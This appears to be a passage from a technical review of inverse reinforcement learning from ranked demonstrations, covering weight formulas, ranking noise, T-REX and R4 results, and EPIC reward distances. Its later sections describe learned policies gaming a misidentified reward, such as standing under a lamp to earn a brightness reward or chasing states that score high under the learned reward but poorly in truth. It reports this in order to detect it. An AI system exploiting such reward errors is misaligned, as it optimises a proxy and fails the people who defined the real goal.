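The baseline should be much worse than the demonstrators. If none is available, they suggest a policy that picks actions uniformly at random.

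This choice can undo the advantage of the constraints. In the counterexample, the demonstrators take a₂ more often than a₁ on average. With a random baseline, the rule gives a₁ and a₂ a reward of 0.5 each, so the learner may still choose the worthless action. In the two rooms, the average demonstrator behaves exactly like the random baseline, and the rule cannot distinguish the true reward from its opposite. A baseline that is wrong in both rooms would make them distinguishable (own calculation), but the crucial information would then come from the baseline.

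Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, describe three approaches to choosing from a feasible set. An algorithm can use any reward in the set as if it were correct, look for the policy that does best under the least favourable reward, or average over the set. They consider the first too optimistic and the second often too cautious and hard to compute. Averaging is simple because returns are linear in the reward, so the policy with the best average return is the best policy for the average reward. But averaging requires a choice of weights, and Lazzati and Metelli show that weighting all rewards between −1 and 1 equally favours some policies in advance. They propose other weightings to remove this bias.

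In the five crossings, the result depends on both the bounds and the selection rule. The table shows the results of Kim and colleagues' rule with a random baseline and of a plain average over the feasible set (own calculation).

| Bounds, from best to worst demonstrator | Feasible values of R(Y) − R(X) | Choice under Kim and colleagues' rule | Choice under the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0 to 0.1 | tie | Y |
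| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.2 | X | Y |

The second set of bounds is only looser than the first, so it is correct if the first is. Yet with the looser bounds, Kim and colleagues' rule leads to X, because more demonstrators went through X and the rule favours what demonstrators did most often. The selection rule therefore reintroduces the majority vote that the constraints had removed.

Kim and colleagues offer two ways to narrow the set of feasible rewards before choosing one. The first adds a margin δ to the first feasibility condition for every state-action pair that nobody visited, so that these pairs look worse than the best alternative. But if δ is no larger than the smallest declared bound, the constant reward remains feasible, because raising every v(s) by the same amount supplies the margin without breaking any bound (own calculation). A larger margin can exclude the constant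 reward, but it also discourages the learner from finding something better than any demonstrator tried. The second adds known differences in performance as constraints of the form r · (dᵢ − dⱼ) ≥ εᵢⱼ, where demonstrator i is better than j by at least εᵢⱼ. These constraints can express a ranking, and any positive εᵢⱼ excludes the constant reward. Unlike the program of Castro and colleagues, this one has no slack variables, so the contradictory ranking of the five crossings would leave no feasible reward.

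The bounds are the hardest part to obtain. A bound that is too small can exclude the true reward, and one that is too large excludes nothing. A person who can rank five demonstrations may not know how far the best one is from the optimum, particularly on a scale where all rewards sum to 1. When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues advise treating them as settings to tune, starting with loose values and tightening them while checking performance on validation data. The guarantees then apply only if the chosen bounds happen to be correct. The version for large environments weakens the guarantees further because it replaces the constraints with penalties, so the learned reward can partly violate the constraints.

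## How much the result depends on the weights and the ranking

In the five crossings, the learner's choice between X and Y changed with the weight formula, the scale of the component rewards and the training loss. Changing the weights always changes the aggregate reward, but the learner behaves differently only if a different policy becomes the best one.

### Regions of weights with the same best policy

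A fixed policy's return under the aggregate reward is the weighted sum of its returns under the component rewards, so it is linear in the weights. A discounted problem with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, at least one of which is optimal. Each policy is therefore best in a region of weights with flat borders, and the best policy changes only where the weights cross a border, at which two policies have equal returns.

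These regions are convex, so a policy that is optimal under two weightings is also optimal under every mixture of them. All non-negative weights that add up to 1 and never favour a worse demonstration are mixtures of the m extreme cases that the centroid formula averages. If a policy is optimal in all m cases, it is therefore optimal under every such formula, which means that a few calculations can check infinitely many formulas.

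A policy that maximises every component reward at once is best under any non-negative weights, so the weights matter only when the demonstrations conflict. This limits what some experiments can show about the weights. In one grid experiment, Puranic and colleagues used one good demonstration and one bad one, with rank weights of 2 and 1. If a route earns the most from the good demonstration's reward and also avoids the penalised obstacle, it is best for any positive weights. Changing the weights to 20 and 1 would then not change the best route under the inferred reward.

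In the five crossings the components do conflict. Y is better when w₅ + w₂ is larger than w₄ + w₃ + w₁, which is the same as

w₅ − w₄ > (w₃ − w₂) + w₁.

The best demonstration's lead in weight over the second best must therefore exceed the third's lead over the fourth plus the weight of the worst. If all weightings that respect the ranking are equally likely, the probability of this is 5/8 (own calculation), so the ranking alone favours Y only slightly.

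### A bound on the loss

Suppose two weightings produce rewards R and R′ that differ by at most e in any state. Over an endless task with discount factor γ, the return of any fixed policy then differs by at most e + γe + γ²e + … = e/(1 − γ).

Let π be the best policy under R and π′ the best under R′. The loss from following π′ when R is the reward has three parts:

J(π | R) − J(π′ | R) = [J(π | R) − J(π | R′)] + [J(π | R′) − J(π′ | R′)] + [J(π′ | R′) − J(π′ | R)].

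The first and third parts are each at most e/(1 − γ). The second is never positive, because π′ is the best policy under R′. The loss is therefore at most 2e/(1 − γ).

This bound is often loose. With weights that add up to 1, the linear formula gives X a reward of 0.533 and Y a reward of 0.467. The centroid formula gives X 0.453 and Y 0.547. So e is 0.08, and with γ = 0.99 the bound is 16. The actual loss from choosing Y when the linear reward applies is 0.067, less than 0.5% of the bound (own calculation).

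Most of the gap arises because the bound assumes a full-size error at every step forever, while a crossing meets X or Y only once. For a single visit, the bound falls to 2e = 0.16. The rest of the gap comes from the second part of the sum, which the bound treats as zero. Y beats X by 0.093 under the centroid reward, and subtracting this from 0.16 gives the actual loss of 0.067. Adding a constant to one of the rewards also raises e, even in an endless task, where the constant doesn't change the best policy.

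However, a small bound does not guarantee similar behaviour. If each weight is the rank raised to the power p, the totals for X and Y are 14.20 and 14.01 at p = 1.5, and 15.99 and 16.16 at p = 1.6. X's share of the combined total falls only from 50.3% to 49.7%, but the learner now goes to cell Y instead of cell X (own calculation).

Near a border, the two routes have almost the same aggregate reward, so choosing the worse one loses little by that measure, but their true rewards may be further apart. If Y were a safe bridge and X a weak one, a change of 0.1 in an arbitrary exponent would determine which one the robot crossed.

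### Swapping two demonstrations

Errors in the ranking can have the same effect. The table shows the learner's choice in the five crossings after a judge swaps two neighbouring demonstrations. It omits the swap of ranks 3 and 4, which changes nothing because both crossings go through X. The last two rows show T-REX's pairwise loss and, among all non-negative weightings that respect the ranking, the share that favour Y (own calculation).

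| Formula | Original ranking | Two worst swapped | Ranks 2 and 3 swapped | Two best swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | X | X | X | X |
| Linear | X | X | Y | X |
| Power, exponent 2 | Y | X | Y | X |
| Reciprocal | Y | Y | Y | X |
| Sum-reciprocal | Y | X | Y | X |
| Rank-order centroid | Y | X | Y | X |
| Fixed ratio 0.716 | X | X | Y | X |
| Exponential, base 2 | Y | Y | Y | X |
| Top three | X | X | Y | X |
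| Centred linear | Y | tie | Y | tie |
| Pairwise loss | Y | tie | Y | tie |
| Share of weightings for Y | 62.5% | 42% | 94% | 0% |

Each swap puts only one of the ten pairs in the wrong order. Swapping the two worst demonstrations flips the centroid weights back to X, by 0.503 to 0.497. The exponential weights still favour Y, by 17 to 14, because they give the lowest ranks little influence. But they are sensitive to mistakes at the top, and if the judge swaps the two best demonstrations, X leads by 21 to 10.

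That last swap removes Y's advantage under every formula in the table. X now has the first, third and fifth places, so Y cannot come out ahead under any non-negative weights that never increase down the ranking. Centred weights produce a tie because some of them are negative.

The pairwise loss agrees with the centred weights in all four columns. After either swap that produces a tie, three of the six pairs that compare X with Y favour X and three favour Y, so the fitted rewards are equal and the route depends on chance in training. Fitting a reward directly to the ranking avoids having to choose a weight formula, but the result still depends on the judge ranking close cases correctly.

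Only equal weights are unaffected by any swap in the ranking, because they ignore it. Stability is therefore useful for comparing methods that use the ranking, but it does not show that a method learned the right reward.

### Missing tests of the weight formula

These flips come from calculation, because the experiments on the temporal-logic method offer no direct evidence. Puranic and colleagues do not vary the rank weights in the main experiments of their original paper or in its appendix. The appendix mentions Mountain Car runs on finer grids of 75 by 75 and 100 by 100 cells, but these change the environment rather than the formula. Puranic and colleagues also count the lack of added hyperparameters, the settings a user has to choose, as an advantage of their method. But making each weight equal to the rank is the p = 1 case of a family of formulas, so the method does have such a setting,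 fixed at 1.

To test their claim that feedback during learning compensates for mis-ranking, one could swap two ranks and train once with the feedback and once without it. The demonstrations would have to conflict, because otherwise neither the swap nor the feedback could make a difference.

### T-REX with wrong rankings

The experiments on ranking errors described here use methods that fit a single reward. Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on Hopper with the nine worst demonstrations from their training run. They sorted these by true return, swapped randomly chosen adjacent demonstrations, and measured the share of pairs in the wrong order. Performance, averaged over nine runs at each noise level, declined gradually as this share grew. They describe the method as relatively robust up to about 15% wrong pairs.

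Nine demonstrations form 36 pairs, so a 15% error rate means about five pairs are in the wrong order. Swaps between neighbours in the ranking mostly affect demonstrations of similar quality, where a wrong label does the least harm. The result does not show that T-REX would tolerate five errors that each placed a very bad demonstration above a very good one.

Random errors in individual comparisons also tend to weaken the learned preference without reversing it. Suppose Y is better than X, and 15% of many independent comparisons between them are wrong. The pairwise loss is then lowest when Y's score exceeds X's by log(0.85/0.15), or 1.73. The gap changes sign only if more than half of the comparisons are wrong (own calculation). The comparisons in T-REX are not fully independent, because it labels many short pieces from each pair of demonstrations. If the pair is in the wrong order, all their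 labels come from the same mistake.

The crowd-sourced rankings are a harder test. Brown and colleagues showed pairs of Atari recordings to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who could answer "Not Sure". They dropped a pair if that was the most common answer or if the vote was tied, which left between 54 and 59 of the 66 pairs per game. The table compares policies trained on these labels with policies trained on the true ranking.

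| Game | Correct labels | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 88.1% | 32 | 221.3 | 253.2 |
| Space Invaders | 84.7% | 600 | 1,032.5 | 1,005.3 |
| Seaquest | 80.4% | 600 | 747.3 | 655.3 |
| Pong | 79.6% | −6 | −2.0 | −13.0 |
| Hero | 77.6% | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Q*bert | 75.9% | 800 | 32,345.8 | 66,082 |
| Beam Rider | 63.0% | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 3,457.2 |
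| Enduro | 58.6% | 84 | 586.8 | 0.03 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of eight games with crowd labels, and in seven with the true ranking. The paper's main text puts the labels' accuracy at 63% to 88%, but its appendix lists 58.6% for Enduro. Brown and colleagues expected the crowd labels to understate human accuracy, since the workers had not made the demonstrations and some may have clicked at random.

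The share of correct labels does not predict the result well. Beam Rider and Enduro differ by about four percentage points in that share, but the Beam Rider policy scored more than twice the best demonstration and the Enduro policy scored almost nothing. In Pong, four out of five labels were correct, yet the policy lost by 13 points on average. The result also depends on which pairs are mislabeled and how easily the reward network can learn the game. Enduro was difficult for T-REX even with correct labels.

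The scores are again the best of three training runs, so they understate the damage. The higher Q*bert score does not mean that bad labels help, because T-REX's earlier success in that game came from a trick.

In a third test, Brown and colleagues replaced the true ranking of the robot demonstrations with the order in which the learning program had produced them. Their method again beat the best demonstration in seven of eight settings, so time order is a usable substitute for a judge on these tasks, though some results were worse or more variable than with the true ranking. On HalfCheetah, average distances were similar, but with 24 demonstrations the standard deviation rose from 4 to 57. On Hopper, the distance fell from 15.1 to 10.7 with nine demonstrations and from 15.8 to 11.2 with eighteen.

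### Newer noise tests

The noise test for TROFI, the offline version of T-REX, moved recordings further within the ranking. Sestini and colleagues ranked only a tenth of one HalfCheetah dataset, yet swapping the positions of 20% of the ranked recordings barely lowered the score. With a constant reward, the policy scores 40.0 on this dataset, less than half as much, so it needed the learned reward.

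If 20% of the recordings in a long ranking exchange places at random, about 13% of all pairs end up in the wrong order (own calculation). That is close to the level T-REX tolerated on Hopper, although the errors here can involve recordings of very different quality.

Kharyal and colleagues tested R4, which learns from ratings, on a task in which a cart balances a double pendulum. They added noise by moving between 10% and 80% of the ratings up or down by one class. Performance fell as the noise increased, but R4 with 80% noise did about as well as the older rating method RbRL with 10%.

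The figure of 80% also overstates the damage to the ranking. With that much noise, a trajectory has a 40% chance of moving up one class and a 40% chance of moving down one. Two trajectories from neighbouring classes change places only if the worse one moves up and the better one moves down, and the probability of that is 16%. Trajectories from classes further apart can at most tie. With the four equal-sized classes used on this task, only about 8% of the pairs from different classes are reversed (own calculation).

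The noise is also unbiased, so it cancels out in the average rating that R4 fits. Kharyal and colleagues acknowledge that noise that corrupts the order, such as adversarial ratings, could be harmful. Ordinary raters can also corrupt the order unintentionally. If they all mistake fast movement for skill, collecting more ratings makes the average more precise but doesn't correct the error.

Together, these tests suggest that fitted rewards can often tolerate scattered errors in perhaps one pair in ten. They are weaker evidence for sets of five demonstrations, where a single error already affects one pair in ten and few other pairs are available to correct it.

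### Rewards that rank well but train badly

A reward can reproduce a correct ranking and still lead to a poor policy. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied how this happens when an algorithm learns from preferences. It found that the problem can get worse when some features correlate with quality without causing it, when the preferences are noisy, or when the learner can observe states only in part.

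Suppose the recordings with better crossings were also made in brighter light. A reward for the right route and a reward for brightness would then rank all the recordings equally well. Testing on held-out recordings would not distinguish the two rewards, because better routes come with brighter light in those too. The difference appears only when a learner maximises the brightness reward, which it can do by standing under a lamp.

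Tien and colleagues observed this pattern in general. Optimising a misidentified reward drove the policy away from the reward's training data, so the predicted reward was high but the true reward was low. A test on held-out demonstrations can miss this problem because it checks the reward only in states that demonstrators visit, while reinforcement learning searches for the states where the reward is highest.

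*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this problem reward confusion. It also discusses a related failure in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right during training. Agents can confuse running to the right with the real goal of getting the coin.

In one of R4's results, the reward that ranked trajectories best did not train the best policy. Kharyal and colleagues measured how similarly each learned reward and the true reward ranked trajectories from training. Their measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. PEBBLE, SURF and QPA are the three competing methods that learn from pairwise preferences. Each cell gives the coefficient, then the policy's average true return.

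| Method | Walker, walking | Cheetah, running | Humanoid, standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| R4 | 0.72; 737 | 0.60; 748 | 0.63; 537 |
| QPA | 0.65; 627 | 0.81; 502 | 0.15; 6 |
| SURF | 0.54; 367 | 0.84; 496 | 0.16; 5 |
| PEBBLE | 0.47; 246 | 0.88; 464 | 0.35; 30 |
| RbRL | 0.26; 77 | 0.02; 111 | −0.01; 5 |

On the walker, the methods rank in the same order on both numbers. On the cheetah, PEBBLE has the highest coefficient, but its policy earned 38% less than R4's. This does not prove that PEBBLE's reward was misidentified. Methods can encounter different trajectories during training, and a set of similar, mostly good runs is harder to rank than a mixed one. The coefficient also measures only order, so it does not distinguish a large gap in quality from a trivial one.

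One of Chen and colleagues' failed Ant variants, whose reward correlated closely with the true one on recorded runs, is a second example.

Removing suspicious features before training can prevent some of these errors. Brown and colleagues hid the Atari score partly to keep the network from learning to read the number of digits. They also covered the oxygen meter in Seaquest, the inventory in Hero and the lower half of the dashboard in Enduro, which shows the car's position in the race. Choosing what to remove requires guessing which features may mislead the network.

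Afterwards, a user can check which parts of the input affect the reward. Brown and colleagues covered each small region of the screen in turn and recorded how much the predicted reward changed. For the highest-rated Space Invaders screen, the reward depended mainly on the protective barriers and not on the position of the player's ship. A user can find a suspicious dependence this way but cannot tell whether a learner will exploit it.

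### Measuring the distance between rewards

Comparing two rewards state by state is misleading, because scaling and potential-based shaping can change every reward value without changing the best policy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance that is unaffected by these changes and can be computed without training a policy.

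The calculation has two steps. The first replaces each reward with a standard version that is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) gives the formula as

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the user chooses the distributions from which the random states S and S′ and the random action A are drawn. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards and converts it to a distance:

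EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. According to *STARC* (2023), it can be written as a distance between standardised rewards scaled to the same size, which is why positive scaling has no effect. DARD, a related distance, uses the same correlation but standardises the rewards differently.

If a reward depends only on the state the learner reaches, the first step only subtracts a constant, so the EPIC distance can be computed from the correlation between the original rewards. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this simplification for tasks with a goal state. The simplification also applies to the aggregate rewards here if the learner receives each reward on entering a state.

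*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* found in tests that the distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted the return of policies trained on the learned reward, even in new environments. The paper also proves that the distance sets an upper limit on the regret of optimal policies, but this does not guarantee that a reward closer to the true one leads to more similar behaviour.

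In the example of the five crossings, on a grid of 25 cells that all count equally, the linear reward (8 for X, 7 for Y) has an EPIC distance of 0.12 from the exponential reward (13 for X, 18 for Y), although the two lead to different choices. A reward of 8 for X and 0 for Y leads to the same choice as the linear reward but is farther from it, at 0.36. Most of the 25 cells have a reward of zero under all three formulas, which largely determines the correlation. If only X and Y count, the distance between the linear and exponential rewards rises to 1 (own calculation). The choice of states can therefore affect the distance more than the difference between the formulas does.

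EPIC also ignores added constants, which can change the best policy when episodes end. In the earlier example of rescaling rewards to between 0 and 1, the original and rescaled rewards have an EPIC distance of 0, but reaching the goal earns a higher return than wandering forever only under the original rewards. For tasks with a natural end, a user should check the length of the learned policy's episodes as well as the EPIC distance.

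### A test for a learned reward

A user without the true reward can still test how much the result depends on arbitrary choices by combining the checks above as follows.

1. Vary the formula. For a weighted sum, train on the best demonstration alone, then on equal weights for the best two, the best three and so on. Repeat with a second method of normalisation. For a fitted reward, compare the pairwise and listwise losses and several random starting points.
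2. Resample the ranking. If the judges' individual answers are available, draw the same number of answers from them at random, with repetition, and rank the demonstrations again. If only the final ranking exists, swap neighbours, starting with the closest cases.
3. Leave out one demonstration at a time, assign new ranks and infer the reward again.
4. For each reward, compute the induced returns of all the demonstrations and count how many ranked pairs are in the right order.
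5. Compute the EPIC distances between the rewards, using states from the demonstrations and from the trained policies.
6. Treat each reward in turn as if it were the true one, and calculate how much return the policies trained on the other rewards would lose.

The calculations in steps 4 and 5 take little compute once the rewards and policies exist. Training takes much more, so a user with many candidate rewards can group them by order and distance and train on a few from each group. Each reward used for training needs several runs, because ordinary variation between runs, such as the standard deviation of 57 on HalfCheetah, could otherwise look like sensitivity to the ranking.

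The problem with the weighted sum in the five crossings already appears at the first step, where the choice changes with the number of top demonstrations included. Leaving out one demonstration has the following effect (own calculation).

| Demonstration left out | Linear weights | Centroid weights | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 5 (best) | X | X | X |
| Rank 4 | Y | Y | Y |
| Rank 3 | Y | Y | Y |
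| Rank 2 | X | Y | Y |
| Rank 1 (worst) | tie | Y | tie |

Under centroid weights, the choice of Y depends only on the best demonstration. Under linear weights, removing either of two middling demonstrations reverses the choice of X. The order of the demonstrations is also evidence against the linear weights, because a reward that favours X correctly orders only two of the six pairs that compare the cells.

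The sixth step measures how much return the user could lose by choosing the wrong route when different weights favour different routes. Choosing Y loses 33% of the best return if equal weights are right and 12.5% if linear weights are right. Choosing X loses 17% under centroid weights and 28% under exponential ones (own calculation). These percentages depend on the zero point of the rewards, so in larger tasks it is better to divide the loss by the gap between the best policy and a fixed reference policy. Neither route is clearly safer here, and no further calculation on the same ranking can settle the choice, so the user needs another judgement that compares the two cells directly.

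The rewards could all agree because they learned the same misleading feature, so the final check should use new behaviour. A judge can compare runs of the trained policy with the best demonstrations without knowing which is which. If the new runs score much higher under the learned reward but the judge rates them lower, the policy has probably exploited an error in the reward. Adding those runs to the ranking and fitting the reward again provides evidence about states that the original demonstrators never reached.
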